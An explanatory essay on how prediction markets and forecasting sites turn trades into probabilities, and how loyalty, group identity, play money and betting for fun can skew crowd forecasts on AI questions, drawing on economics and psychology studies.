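# How entertainment and group identity affect crowd forecasts about AI

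## What does a price on a forecasting platform mean?

Forecasting platforms are websites that gather many people's estimates of a future event and publish a single probability. Most of the large ones are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana that users cannot cash out. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and earn points for accuracy. The four platforms carry hundreds of questions about artificial intelligence, from which company will have the best model next month to whether AI will kill everyone.

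Some people trade on forecasting platforms for fun, as a joke, or out of loyalty to a community with strong views about AI. Their trades move a price as far as trades of the same size based on research, so the price doesn't only reflect the crowd's considered judgement. How much this matters depends partly on how each platform turns trades into a price.

### Shares, order books and scores

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) explains Kalshi using a contract on US inflation. On 7 May 2025, a "yes" share cost 32 cents. It would pay $1 if consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April, and nothing otherwise. Someone who put the chance at 40% would expect an average payout of 40 cents, a gain of 8 cents per share. At 25%, they would expect to lose 7 cents. Buying is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance is above 32%, which is why people read the price as a probability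 of roughly 32%.

Kalshi's users set this price by trading with each other. One user, the maker, posts an offer to buy "yes" or "no" at a stated price, and another user, the taker, accepts it. The list of open offers is called the order book. On that day, the lowest price for "yes" was 32 cents and the lowest price for "no" was 72 cents. The "no" was available only because another user had offered to buy "yes" at 28 cents. Kalshi's page showed 28%, the price of the last trade, but a reader could reasonably have put the market's estimate anywhere from 28% to 32%. The order book also showed how much money it would take to move the price. Only $33.60 worth of "yes" shares was on offer at 32 cents, but another $3,336 worth was on offer at 33 cents, so a buyer spending $1,000 would have raised the lowest price by only one cent.

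Polymarket also matches each buyer of "yes" with a trader on the other side, as The New Critic describes. Both exchanges have grown quickly. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in January 2026 that prediction markets were trading billions of dollars a month, and that sport made up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

An order book works badly when few people are trading, because an offer can wait for days without a match. Manifold therefore adds an automated market maker, a formula that users can always trade with and that sets the price from the shares it holds. According to its user guide, Manifold matches each trade first with other users' open offers and then with the formula. Buying "yes" shares pushes the price up, and buying "no" shares pushes it down. Every question has a price, commonly 50%, before anyone has traded on it. The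 percentage alone does not show how many people have traded.

Forecasters on Metaculus stake nothing, so answering one question doesn't leave them with less to stake on another. The site combines their answers into a community forecast and awards points after the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) described a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine that offered one user 58 points if it did and 32 if it did not. Metaculus gave points either way to encourage people to take part, but under the rules at the time, someone who clicked through hundreds of questions on gut feeling could outscore a careful forecaster who spent an hour on each.

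### Calibration and the Brier score

Once questions resolve, anyone can check the forecasts' calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. On a well-calibrated site, about 40% of the questions priced at 40% resolve "yes". Calibration alone is a weak test. If 40% of all questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% to every one is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

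The Brier score also takes account of how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to two events, and only the first happens:

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49  
Brier score = (0.09 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.29

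Answering 50% to both would have scored 0.25, so the forecaster did slightly worse than someone who claimed to know nothing.

Squaring the gap also gives people a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and reports *r* expects a score of (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *r* equals *q*. Contestants do not always respond to this incentive. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, examined a free American football contest with this type of scoring rule, where players were told outright that truthful answers earned the most points on average. About 40% of players still answered 0% or 100% in at least a tenth of their games. Among the top-scoring 5% of players, only 5% did so.

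Both measures need many resolved questions, because an event priced at 10% can happen without the price being wrong. If no similar questions have resolved, there is no track record, and a reader has to rely on theory about how prices relate to traders' beliefs.

### When a price equals the average belief

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, gave the first formal analysis of what a price means when traders disagree. He assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected winnings, so each spends an entire budget on whichever side that trader thinks is underpriced. He also assumes that no trader is large enough to move the price and that traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs.

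When a "yes" share costs 10 cents, a "no" share costs 90 cents. Every "yes" share needs a matching "no" share, so traders spend nine dollars on "no" for each dollar on "yes". This means one trader in ten believes the chance is above 10% and the other nine believe it is below, but the price doesn't show how far above or below. If the "yes" buyers are certain of the event and everyone else's estimate is just under 10%, the average belief is about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. If the "yes" buyers' estimate is just above 10% and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, the average is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, a price *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

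At a price of 50%, traders' average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, compared with 1% to 19% at a price of 10%. Manski treats prices near zero or one as more informative because the range is narrower in percentage points. For someone preparing for a disaster, the ratio may matter more, and it is larger at the low price because 19% is nineteen times 1%, while 75% is only three times 25%. If budgets vary with beliefs, the result applies to dollars instead of people. At a price of 10%, one dollar in ten then comes from traders who put the probability above 10%, and all of that money could come from one rich trader.

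Few people stake everything they have on a small edge. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz independently reworked the problem for more cautious traders. Their main case is logarithmic utility, which describes someone who values a doubling of wealth equally whether it starts from $100 or $1,000. Such a trader buys

shares = wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

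where a negative number means "no" shares. At a price of 10 cents, a trader with $100 who puts the chance at 15% buys about 56 "yes" shares, and one who puts it at 5% buys about 56 "no" shares. Purchases grow in step with the gap between belief and price, so the two sides balance only where the gaps above and below the price cancel out, and that point is the average belief. Gjerstad proves this for any distribution of beliefs. Where wealth and belief go together, Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the price becomes an average weighted by wealth.

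*Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that when traders share the same attitude to risk, the price is guaranteed to equal their average belief only if they have logarithmic utility. With other attitudes to risk, the two can still be equal in particular cases, such as when beliefs are spread evenly around their average and traders respond equally to a given gap between price and belief in either direction.

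Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue that the gap between a market's price and its traders' average belief is usually small, and that Manski had analysed the worst case. When they simulated traders whose beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price and average belief typically differed by less than one point. They also examined the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, the market price for a George W. Bush win was 55%, while polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Under every combination of assumptions they tried, the estimated average belief was between 54% and 59%. This was an easy test because the models differ least near 50%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn about prices close to zero or one, widely scattered beliefs and traders with an unusual taste for risk. Questions on AI catastrophe often combine a low price with wide disagreement, so the simulations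 are least relevant to them.

Experimental evidence complicates the theory. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin measured laboratory participants' attitudes to risk and grouped them into markets accordingly. This grouping had no significant effect on prices, but the trading format did. Prices came closer to the average belief when people traded continuously than when everyone submitted orders for a single sale. After trading, participants' beliefs had moved towards the prices they had seen, but not towards the truth. On a site that always displays its price, price and belief may therefore agree partly because people adjust their beliefs to the price.

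*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because the case for prediction markets is that prices forecast well, whatever they reveal about the average trader. That is a fair defence for elections and inflation figures, where forecasts can regularly be checked against outcomes, but a weaker one for a question that will not resolve for decades.

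All the formal results above assume that people trade for the payoff, though the dispute over risk tends to obscure this. Wolfers and Zitzewitz sketch one exception, which is "entertainment-motivated" trading at low stakes. If everyone holds the same belief and trades only for excitement, the price stays at that belief as long as traders also want their fun to be cheap, because they will refuse to pay more than the shares are worth. If something draws more of them to one side, as loyalty draws bettors to the Boston Red Sox, the price stays there only if enough bargain-hunters or profit-seekers take the other side.

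### Manifold's currency and its users

The payoff assumption looks weakest on Manifold. The company started in December 2021, and the site had around 10,000 active users two years later (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). In August 2024 it hosted well over 2,000 open markets, compared with 504 on Polymarket and 312 on Kalshi. It can host so many because users write the questions and also decide how they turned out. A question's creator may use personal judgement to decide the outcome, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Creators may also trade on their own questions, and the site's guide suggests betting on one's own goals as a source of motivation.

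Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, its play money, and they can earn more through good trades, daily streaks and referrals. Mana's value has changed several times. In 2022, users could buy it at 100 mana to the dollar and convert it into charitable donations at the same rate, but they could not sell it (Manifold's *Community FAQ*, 2022). Manifold (2023) capped donations at $10,000 a month from January 2024 and said that the median monthly total was less than half of that. In April 2024, the company announced that donating a dollar would soon cost 1,000 mana instead of 100, and gave users a short period to donate at the old rate. Rasooly and Rozzi found that the value of donations to the site's most popular charity fund rose more than 200-fold in the following week, so at least some users cared about what their mana could buy.

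The company next let users win cash. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) linked the move to unimpressive growth and revenue, and explained that a "sweepstakes" format offered a way around American gambling law. Users could bet on selected questions in a second currency, sweepcash, and withdraw their winnings as dollars. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* said that they could not exchange mana for sweepcash, money or goods. The experiment ran from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*. Mana still has no cash value, and it is unclear whether users can donate it today. Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review* lists charity among its uses, but a question that a user posted on Manifold in 2026 treats a major charity programme as something the site might add.

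In a March 2025 letter to investors, Manifold said that its cash markets had attracted less use than it hoped and had confused people who associated the site with play money. It would now aim to become "the leading platform for AI forecasting and discussion". Manifold also claimed that a significant fraction of its active users worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading firm Jane Street. This claim is a sales pitch, and Manifold gave no count. If it is right, though, some of the people trading on AI questions know a good deal about the subject, and some have a professional stake in the answer.

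The other evidence on who uses the site is an informal survey cited by Rasooly and Rozzi, who caution that respondents chose whether to take part. Most respondents were men, most lived in the United States, and they were much more likely to vote Democratic than Republican. Most said they belonged to or were interested in the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, and many said the same of effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Both movements have debated the dangers of AI for years.

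People come to Manifold to play as well as to forecast. The site's guide calls it a "social prediction game" whose traders compete for prestige. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, co-founder Austin Chen described the niche the site had found as "a fun game to bet on the news".

### Three kinds of AI question

How much these doubts affect the price on a question about AI depends on the question. Some questions resolve within months against a public record. MNX, a real-money exchange that two of Manifold's founders set up, according to Digital Today, mostly offers contracts on questions of this kind. Its announcement, *Manifold spin-off MNX*, lists contracts on AI benchmark scores, the rental price of AI chips, and the value of Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026. Traders are paid soon, and as contracts resolve, they build a track record that anyone can use to check the prices.

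Other questions, such as whether AI systems will do most paid work by 2045, will have a clear answer, but only after many years. Someone will be there to collect the winnings, but a trader has to leave funds in place until then and trust the platform to survive and its currency to keep its value. Anyone who bought such a share on Manifold in early 2022 saw the amount that each unit of its currency, mana, could donate to charity fall by nine-tenths within about two years. The calibration record is also of limited help, because it covers only resolved questions, and a young platform has none with a twenty-year horizon.

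A "yes" share on whether AI will kill everyone by a given date can never pay its holder, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect. The models that link price to belief through the expected payoff therefore do not apply to such questions.

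## Do people bet to show which side they are on?

Anyone who buys a share that can never pay out must want something other than the payout. The same may be true of some people who trade on ordinary questions. An expressive trade is one that a person expects to lose money on but makes for pleasure, or for what it shows about them. A football supporter who backs their own team at poor odds may be making one, and so may someone who buys "yes" on an AI disaster because everyone they know is worried about AI.

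### What loyalty costs

A trader who spends an amount *x* on "yes" at price *p* receives *x*/*p* shares. If the trader believes the chance is *b*, those shares will pay *xb*/*p* on average, which gives

expected loss = *x* − *xb*/*p* = *x*(1 − *b*/*p*)

When *b* is below *p*, a trader who cares only about winnings would buy "no". An expressive trader still buys "yes" if the expressive benefit outweighs the expected loss.

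Suppose the price is 10%, and someone who believes the chance is 2% spends 100 mana on "yes". They get 1,000 shares, which they expect to pay 20 mana on average, so they expect to lose 80 mana. At Manifold's early exchange rate, 80 mana was worth 80 cents in charitable donations. After the 2024 devaluation, it was worth 8 cents. With a $100 bet on the same terms at a real-money exchange, they would expect to lose $80. The expected loss on Manifold is somewhat larger than 80 mana, because the price rises while the purchase goes through.

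The formula also gives the largest trade someone would make to express a feeling. If showing loyalty is worth 80 cents to them, they will spend up to $1 at a real-money exchange, 100 mana at the early rate, or 1,000 mana after the devaluation. If people valued mana only for donations and enjoyed a large trade no more than a small one, the devaluation should have made expressive trades ten times larger. Neither assumption is quite right. An 80-mana loss is 8% of what a new user starts with, and Rasooly and Rozzi point out that Manifold also motivates people with leaderboards and published statistics, where a bad trade hurts their results.

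### Who should correct the price?

When loyal traders push a price too high, other people can profit by buying "no". In the example, a "no" share costs 0.9 mana and has a 98% chance of paying one mana, so the average gain is about 9%. But taking the other side of all 1,000 "yes" shares requires 900 mana, nine times what the loyal trader spent. The expected profit is 80 mana, which equals the loyal trader's expected loss. If that amount is worth only 8 cents, few people will research the question to earn it.

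Election markets suggest that correction can work well when the rewards are larger. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) studied a market on the 1988 US presidential election. The traders showed substantial bias on average, yet the market's prices forecast the result better than opinion polls did. The paper attributes this to marginal traders, whose buying and selling moves the price, because enough of them were unbiased.

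Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999), in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, reviewed this market and its successors, in which people invested their own money. Traders who preferred a party overestimated its chances, interpreted the news as more favorable to it than other traders did, and put more money into its contracts. Still, the final prices missed the election results by an average of only 2.39 percentage points across 106 contracts in 20 markets, and by 1.75 points in four large North American markets.

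These contracts paid out in proportion to the votes or seats that a party won, so the errors are in vote or seat share. They do not show whether loyal traders would distort the probability of an unlikely event. Forsythe and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct test of the marginal-trader explanation. Elections are also a favourable case because loyal traders on both sides have biases that partly cancel out, and because everyone learns the result within months.

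In a larger election market, profit-seekers did not close a price gap. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, used the record of every trade in the 2012 US presidential market on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. They followed 5,906 accounts that had traded on Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. About 87% of these traders, who accounted for 32% of the volume, never switched from favouring one candidate to favouring the other. Another 7%, with 37% of the volume, strongly favoured one side. Fewer than 1% were arbitrageurs, who profit from inconsistent prices without taking a view on the result, and they supplied 16% of the volume. The remaining 6%, with 15% of the volume, were willing to back either candidate.

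The 87% figure overstates how many traders were loyal. More than half of all accounts made fewer than ten trades, and 12% made only one, which gave them no chance to switch. A trader who always thought Obama's price was too low would also have stayed on one side, even with no attachment to him. Rothschild and Sethi think many traders read the same news differently, and suggest wishful thinking as a plausible reason. They cite earlier research on the 1980 election, in which more than 80% of each main candidate's supporters expected their candidate to win. The trading record was anonymous, so Rothschild and Sethi could not tell from it which party a trader supported.

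For the last few months of the 2012 campaign, Obama's price on Intrade was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than on Betfair, a larger exchange offering almost the same contract. Traders could try to profit from the gap by buying Obama shares on Intrade and selling them on Betfair, but they had to deposit the full amount at both exchanges, risk changes in the value of the pound, and give Betfair 2% to 5% of any winnings. One trader placed more than a third of all the money bet on Romney at Intrade and lost almost $6.9 million. Rothschild and Sethi consider it plausible that this trader hoped to help Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout by making his victory look more likely. If so, the bets were meant to influence other people, and the risk of losing millions was not enough to deter the trader.

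In another version of their paper, Rothschild and Sethi describe wishful thinking on Intrade as widespread but the market's forecasts as highly accurate. Both can be true if biased traders still respond to news. After a good poll for Obama, a trader who always thinks Obama is underpriced may buy more of his contracts, and one who always thinks Romney is underpriced may buy fewer of Romney's. The price then moves in the right direction, though its level depends on how much money each side has.

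Some platforms' rules make it harder to correct prices. Schmitz and Rothschild (2019), in *Understanding market functionality and trading success*, examined PredictIt, an American site for political bets. High fees, a ban on automated trading and a limit of one account per person left little to gain from skilful trading. On Manifold, the low value of mana has a similar effect. The resolution date also matters because a 9% gain is attractive over a month but poor over twenty years. A whale, a trader with far more currency than most, could keep the price of an extinction question high for longer than small traders could afford to bet against it.

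A wrong price also gets corrected only if some trader is confident that it is wrong. Traders can check a 10% price on an election against polls and past results. They have less evidence for judging the price of an AI catastrophe, so a cautious trader may decide that the crowd knows something they do not and leave the price alone. Some of the people best placed to correct the price may also share the group loyalty that raised it.

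### Refusing to bet against one's own side

Loyalty can raise a price even if nobody bets to show support. If people think their own side is overpriced but refuse to bet against it, the market loses traders who would have brought the price down.

*Betting Your Favorite to Win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2016) studied the refusal to bet against one's own side among supporters of American presidential candidates and of teams in several sports. In two of the experiments, college sports fans were offered a free bet that paid a real $5 if their own team lost. Even a fan who was 99% sure of victory should have accepted, because the bet was free and had some chance of paying. More than 45% turned it down. Optimism about the team can't explain that unless those fans thought defeat was impossible.

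According to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, the researchers also considered superstition, fear of reprisals, and moral discomfort at profiting from suffering as reasons people refuse such bets. They found no evidence for any of these, and fans were willing to bet on outcomes that would make a rival team's supporters miserable. People readily accepted bets that had no bearing on their loyalties. They also became more willing to bet against their own side as the payout rose, which fits the idea that people weigh loyalty against money.

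Morewedge and colleagues conclude that fans were protecting their view of themselves. A fan who took the money would have seen it as evidence of being a poor supporter. Psychologists and economists call this self-signalling, and Bénabou and Henkel discuss it in a review of research on identity and self-image. Self-signalling needs no audience, so a person can do it through an anonymous account.

Refusing a free bet shows that loyalty exists, but not how much it matters compared with biased belief. *The Price of Identity* (Donkor, Götte and colleagues, 2023) separated the two among supporters of English Premier League football teams. Fans stated the probability of various results and then placed bets with real consequences, according to *Der Preis der Identität*, a page on the project from the Swiss university UniDistance. Some matches involved their own team, and others were similar but had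 no team they favoured. These neutral matches showed how each fan bet when only beliefs and the odds mattered. Marketplace's *What the passion of soccer fans reveals about economic decision making* (2024) reports that 800 people in Kenya and 1,600 in the UK placed nearly 40,000 bets.

In a study by Donkor and colleagues, fans overestimated their own team's chances by 10% to 18% and put about 20% more of their budget on it than on neutral teams. Using a model of how people divide a budget between bets, the researchers attributed 30% to 44% of the additional betting to excess optimism. They attributed the remaining 56% to 70% to reluctance to profit from the team's defeat, as if fans valued such winnings at 17% to 27% less than other money. This reluctance was stronger when the team was doing badly, which the researchers interpreted as people recommitting to a losing team because their identity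 was threatened.

The split between optimism and reluctance depends on the model, but it suggests that better information would not remove all the bias. The financial cost to fans was small, roughly 0.5% to 2.7% of their betting budgets. The experiment measured fans' own bets, not bookmakers' odds, so it does not show whether loyalty on this scale would change prices.

A rough calculation suggests that this kind of reluctance could matter more when an event is unlikely. At a price of 10%, a "no" share costs 90 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. A trader who values that dollar at 73 to 83 cents will refuse to buy "no", even if they are certain the event won't happen. If they discount only the 10-cent profit, they still value it at 7 or 8 cents, and will buy if they put the chance of the event at 2%. The effect on a low price therefore depends heavily on whether loyal traders discount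 the whole payout or only the profit.

Miao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy*, found that a bet can also appeal to people because it fits their political side's story. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,148 Americans estimated the chances of political and economic events and chose between sums of money and bets that paid $5 if an event happened. Their choices showed how much each bet was worth to them. Some bets paid only if two things happened, such as a Kamala Harris victory and a fall in unemployment. Such a bet is never more likely to pay than a bet on either event alone.

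In 44% of cases, participants placed a higher value on a bet that their candidate would win and the economy would improve than on a bet on at least one of those outcomes alone, even though the combined bet could not be more likely to pay off. When the win was paired with bad economic news, the figure was 33%. Part of this 11-percentage-point gap arose because participants made the same mistake when they stated probabilities, but about 8 points remained after allowing for that. The gap disappeared when the researchers replaced the economic news with something meaningless, such as whether a digit in the unemployment rate would be odd or even.

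Participants also overvalued bets on bad news. In 42% of cases, they overvalued a bet that the other side would win and the economy would decline, compared with 32% for a bet that the other side would win and the economy would improve. People can therefore pay too much for a gloomy bet that fits their group's views, even though they don't want the outcome. The pattern was strong among Democrats and almost absent among Republicans, so it may not apply to every group.

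### Answers that cost nothing

In an ordinary survey, people can support their side without losing money. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review article, describes the possibility of "cheerleading", in which people believe one answer to a factual question but give another to support their party. Researchers test for this by paying some respondents for accurate answers and checking whether the gap between the answers of each party's supporters shrinks.

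Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked participants in two nationally representative American surveys about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. The surveys were held in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, and a randomly chosen group received $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Among unpaid supporters of either party, 39.6% of answers were wrong in the direction that suited their party, and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction. Payment cut the difference from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. Bullock and colleagues found broadly similar results in a separate experiment published the same year.

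In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues showed another group a message asking them to answer as accurately as possible, without offering any money. The message reduced the bias about as much as the $2 payment did, which suggests that a strong expectation of accuracy can partly replace a financial incentive. Manifold uses play money, but its calibration statistics and leaderboards may have a similar effect. However, the survey participants had no audience to impress, whereas Manifold traders can argue for their position in the comments.

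Two further results from Prior and colleagues are less encouraging for questions about AI. Payments and appeals had about half as much effect when the wording mentioned President Bush, although the difference could have been due to chance. Without an incentive, the bias was greatest among people who knew the most about politics. They had more accurate information but also seem to have felt more pressure to support their side. With an incentive, the link between knowledge and bias disappeared. A knowledgeable crowd can therefore still give partisan answers if its members have no reason to be accurate.

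Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, extended the method to inflation forecasts. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and a similar number in March 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency. Some participants received a fixed follow-up payment of $4 a year later, and others received up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecast was. Among participants without the accuracy payment, the average Democratic forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% between the two surveys, while the Republican forecast fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. The accuracy payment reduced the overall gap between the two parties' forecasts by about 70%.

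Rholes and Wabitsch also showed everyone the same projections from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Members of different parties reacted differently when they were not paid for accuracy, but the difference largely vanished when they were. This suggests that most of the original gap was cheap talk, meaning statements that people make because they lose nothing by making them. The remaining disagreement was concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy and whose party was out of power. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute it to beliefs distorted by sentiment.

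Payment does not always reduce partisan disagreement so much. Rholes and Wabitsch cite a 2021 experiment by Peterson and Iyengar in which payment closed about a third of the gap between the parties on politically charged topics such as climate change. How much of the gap closes seems to vary with the subject and the design of the experiment.

Every prediction market rewards accuracy to some extent, so traders should misstate their beliefs less than people answering an unpaid survey. This is true even with play money, as long as users care about their balances. But the payments in these experiments were larger than the amounts at stake in many Manifold trades. Prior and colleagues offered up to $10 for five correct answers, while the trader in the earlier example gave up 8 cents' worth of donations.

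### Telling the motives apart

Someone who bets too much on their own side may want to impress others, want to feel loyal, or sincerely believe their side will win. All three reasons lead to the same trade, but people with different reasons respond differently when a researcher changes who can see the trade or what they stand to gain.

| Motive | Nobody else can see the trade | Free bet against own side | Payment for accuracy |
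|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling to others | The bias disappears | Accepts in private | Reports true belief if the payment is large enough |
| Loyalty to oneself | The bias remains | Refuses, unless the payout is large enough | Reports true belief if the payment is large enough |
| Sincere wishful belief | The bias remains | Accepts | Gives much the same answer |

Paying people for correct answers can't by itself show whether they wanted to impress others or to feel loyal, because enough money should overcome both motives. Payment may also change sincere answers. Prior and colleagues note that people without a ready answer often guess in their party's favour, and that a reason to be accurate can prompt them to think again. The gap between parties may therefore narrow partly because people think harder.

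Anonymous betting is a better test of whether an audience matters. Traders in the election markets that Forsythe and colleagues reviewed were completely anonymous but still favoured their own party, so they can't have done so mainly to impress other traders. Their trades don't show whether they acted from loyalty or wishful belief. Separating the two requires either offering traders a free bet against their own side or comparing their stated beliefs with their bets, as in the football experiment.

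An experiment that combined these methods could estimate all three motives at once. Researchers would ask participants for probabilities, let them trade, and then offer them a free bet against their side, while randomly making some people's choices public. If the bias was larger when choices were public, the difference would measure signalling to others. If people trading privately bet more on their own side than their stated probabilities justified, and refused the free bet, that would indicate loyalty. Any remaining gap between the two sides' probabilities would reflect sincere bias or honest disagreement. To separate those two, researchers would need to compare the probabilities with outcomes over many questions.

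### Are views on AI risk a group badge?

People who follow AI often exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Stating a p(doom) is more like answering an unpaid survey than making a trade, because no money depends on the number. If people now use their views on AI to show which group they belong to, p(doom) estimates should be especially likely to differ from what they really believe.

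None of the experiments above asked about AI, so they can't show how often people trade on AI questions to support a group. They show that the motive exists in sport and party politics, where people have had a lifetime to form attachments. Many Manifold users have links to communities that worry about AI, but people may join those communities because they already think AI is dangerous. Members of a group may give similar probabilities out of loyalty, or because they have read and accepted the same arguments.

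A football fan wants the team to win, so wishful thinking and loyalty both favour the same bet. They can conflict when people bet on AI catastrophe. Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everyone, so wishful thinking favours "no", even for a person whose friends warn about that outcome and whose loyalty therefore favours "yes". A high price on catastrophe is therefore poor evidence of wishful thinking, but it could still reflect the gloomy storytelling that Miao and colleagues found. On a question about which company will have the best model, an employee's hopes and loyalty favour the same answer, as a fan's do.

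The direction of any group effect is also uncertain. People who think fears about AI are exaggerated may enjoy buying "no" as much as worried people enjoy buying "yes". At a price of 10%, however, with a formula like Manifold's, a small "yes" purchase moves the price nine times as far as a "no" purchase of the same amount, because "yes" shares cost one-ninth as much. Equal spending on each side would therefore tend to push a low price up. Some communities also take pride in being well calibrated, and a careless bet on either side would embarrass their members.

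Researchers could look for the motive in existing records, because some people both forecast on Metaculus and trade on Manifold. If someone gives an event a 2% chance on Metaculus while buying "yes" on the same event at 10% on Manifold, the trade is hard to explain as a bet on the outcome. The trader may hope to sell the shares at a higher price before the question resolves, so the comparison is most informative for traders who hold their shares until then.

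## Does betting for fun distort prices?

A bet can offer entertainment as well as the pleasure of loyalty. Someone who puts $10 on a football match may expect to lose 50 cents on average and still think it money well spent, because the match becomes more exciting to watch. Economists call this kind of bet consumption, because the bettor is buying entertainment, as with a cinema ticket, and the expected loss is what it costs.

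Bets made for fun distort a price only if they favour one answer and too few profit-seekers take the other side. Errors should therefore be largest where one answer is much more amusing than the other and correcting the price pays little.

### Votes for a book review

In February 2022, Scott Alexander listed six books he was thinking of reviewing and opened a Manifold question for each on whether a review would get at least 125 "likes". Only 44% of his book reviews had done that well, yet all six prices were above 44%, and many were much higher. One of the high prices was for a dry textbook on a notoriously obscure school of psychoanalysis.

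Alexander guessed on Astral Codex Ten that readers were buying "yes" to vote for the reviews they wanted, and that they didn't buy "no" on the other books because people in a poll don't normally vote against things. He thought more serious traders left the prices alone because the questions could take a year to resolve. If he never reviewed a book, Manifold would cancel the trades on it, and the traders would have tied up their mana for no gain.

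The cost of locking up mana explains only part of this. At a price of 70%, a "no" share costs 0.30 mana. If the true chance is 44%, the share is worth 0.56 mana once the review appears, a gain of 87%. If Alexander was going to review just one of the six books, each equally likely, the expected gain falls to about 14%, which is still decent for a wait of up to a year, at least on a small trade. Traders may have had better uses for their mana, but they may also have doubted that 44% was right.

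They had some reason to. A member of Manifold's team pointed out in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that anyone who bet "yes" could like the review and ask friends to do the same. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page of data on Alexander's questions, lists seven such questions, each with between 32 and 56 traders. That many traders couldn't supply 125 likes, but they could lift a review from 90 to 125. Another reader wrote that they would click "like" more often now that they knew Alexander was counting. The old base rate may therefore have been too low for later reviews.

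The seven final prices are inconclusive. They ranged from 42% to 95%, and six were above 44%. Alexander did review the psychoanalysis textbook, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, and the last price on that question was 66%. Three of his other questions were about whether an upcoming post would get more than 100 likes, and their last prices were between 97% and 100%. He had already decided to publish those posts, so nobody had to vote for them. High prices on likes could therefore arise without voting, though these questions had a lower threshold and the posts were not book reviews.

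Voting remains a plausible explanation for the book prices, but this case is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. A better test would have been to ask the same traders which books they wanted him to review, and then check whether they had bought "yes" on those books.

### Jokes and self-referential questions

Some Manifold questions aren't meant to inform anyone. When Scott Alexander looked at the site for his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2022, its second-biggest question was about a stray cat named Midnight, and one user had turned a question into an opinion poll. A wrong price on the cat question does no harm, but the biggest question was whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Manifold had it at 36%, while other forecasting sites gave between 48% and 60% on similar questions. Alexander spent some of his own mana, the site's play money, pushing the price up, but it soon fell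 back. Russia invaded later that month. One event can't show which probability was right, but the example suggests that large errors also occur on serious subjects.

Other questions are self-referential. The outcome of Whales vs Minnows, a 2023 Manifold question, depended on how its own traders bet rather than on an outside event. Its creator wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that they had lost $29,000, about a fifth of their savings. They had also spent hundreds of hours on serious forecasting, and described this as "playing some games on the side for fun". Another user had already lost about $6,000 on an earlier self-referential question. Manifold refunded the $29,000, which the creator questioned because it might encourage others to take similar risks.

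Betting with play money can become expensive when users can buy more of it. At 100 mana to the dollar, $29,000 bought 2.9 million mana, or 2,900 times what Manifold gives a new user.

Self-referential questions can also attract a few very rich traders. Accrue's *Manifold Markets* ranks the site's questions by trading volume, and the fifth-largest was about how high its own volume would go. On that question, 51 people traded 13.9 million mana, an average of about 270,000 each. The sixth-largest was about whether AI will be able to make a full-length film by early 2028, and 4,463 people traded 12.2 million mana on it, an average of about 2,700 each.

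Sometimes a joke changes the outcome people are betting on instead of the price. Astral Codex Ten describes a market where people bet on which words would be said on an earnings call by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out several of those words. He later said he had been trolling, and money was probably not his motive, since he is worth about $10 billion and the market was worth about $50,000.

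### How mana from games reaches serious questions

Manifold has good commercial reasons to host games. Manifold's *For rat-adjacent creators*, a letter inviting a blogger to join its creator programme, describes the site as "an ongoing social game" and offers $1,000 plus a bonus of up to $24,000. The site used to give creators mana for attracting traders, and later gave them a share of trading fees instead. Both arrangements rewarded creators for writing questions that people wanted to trade on, whether or not anyone needed the answers.

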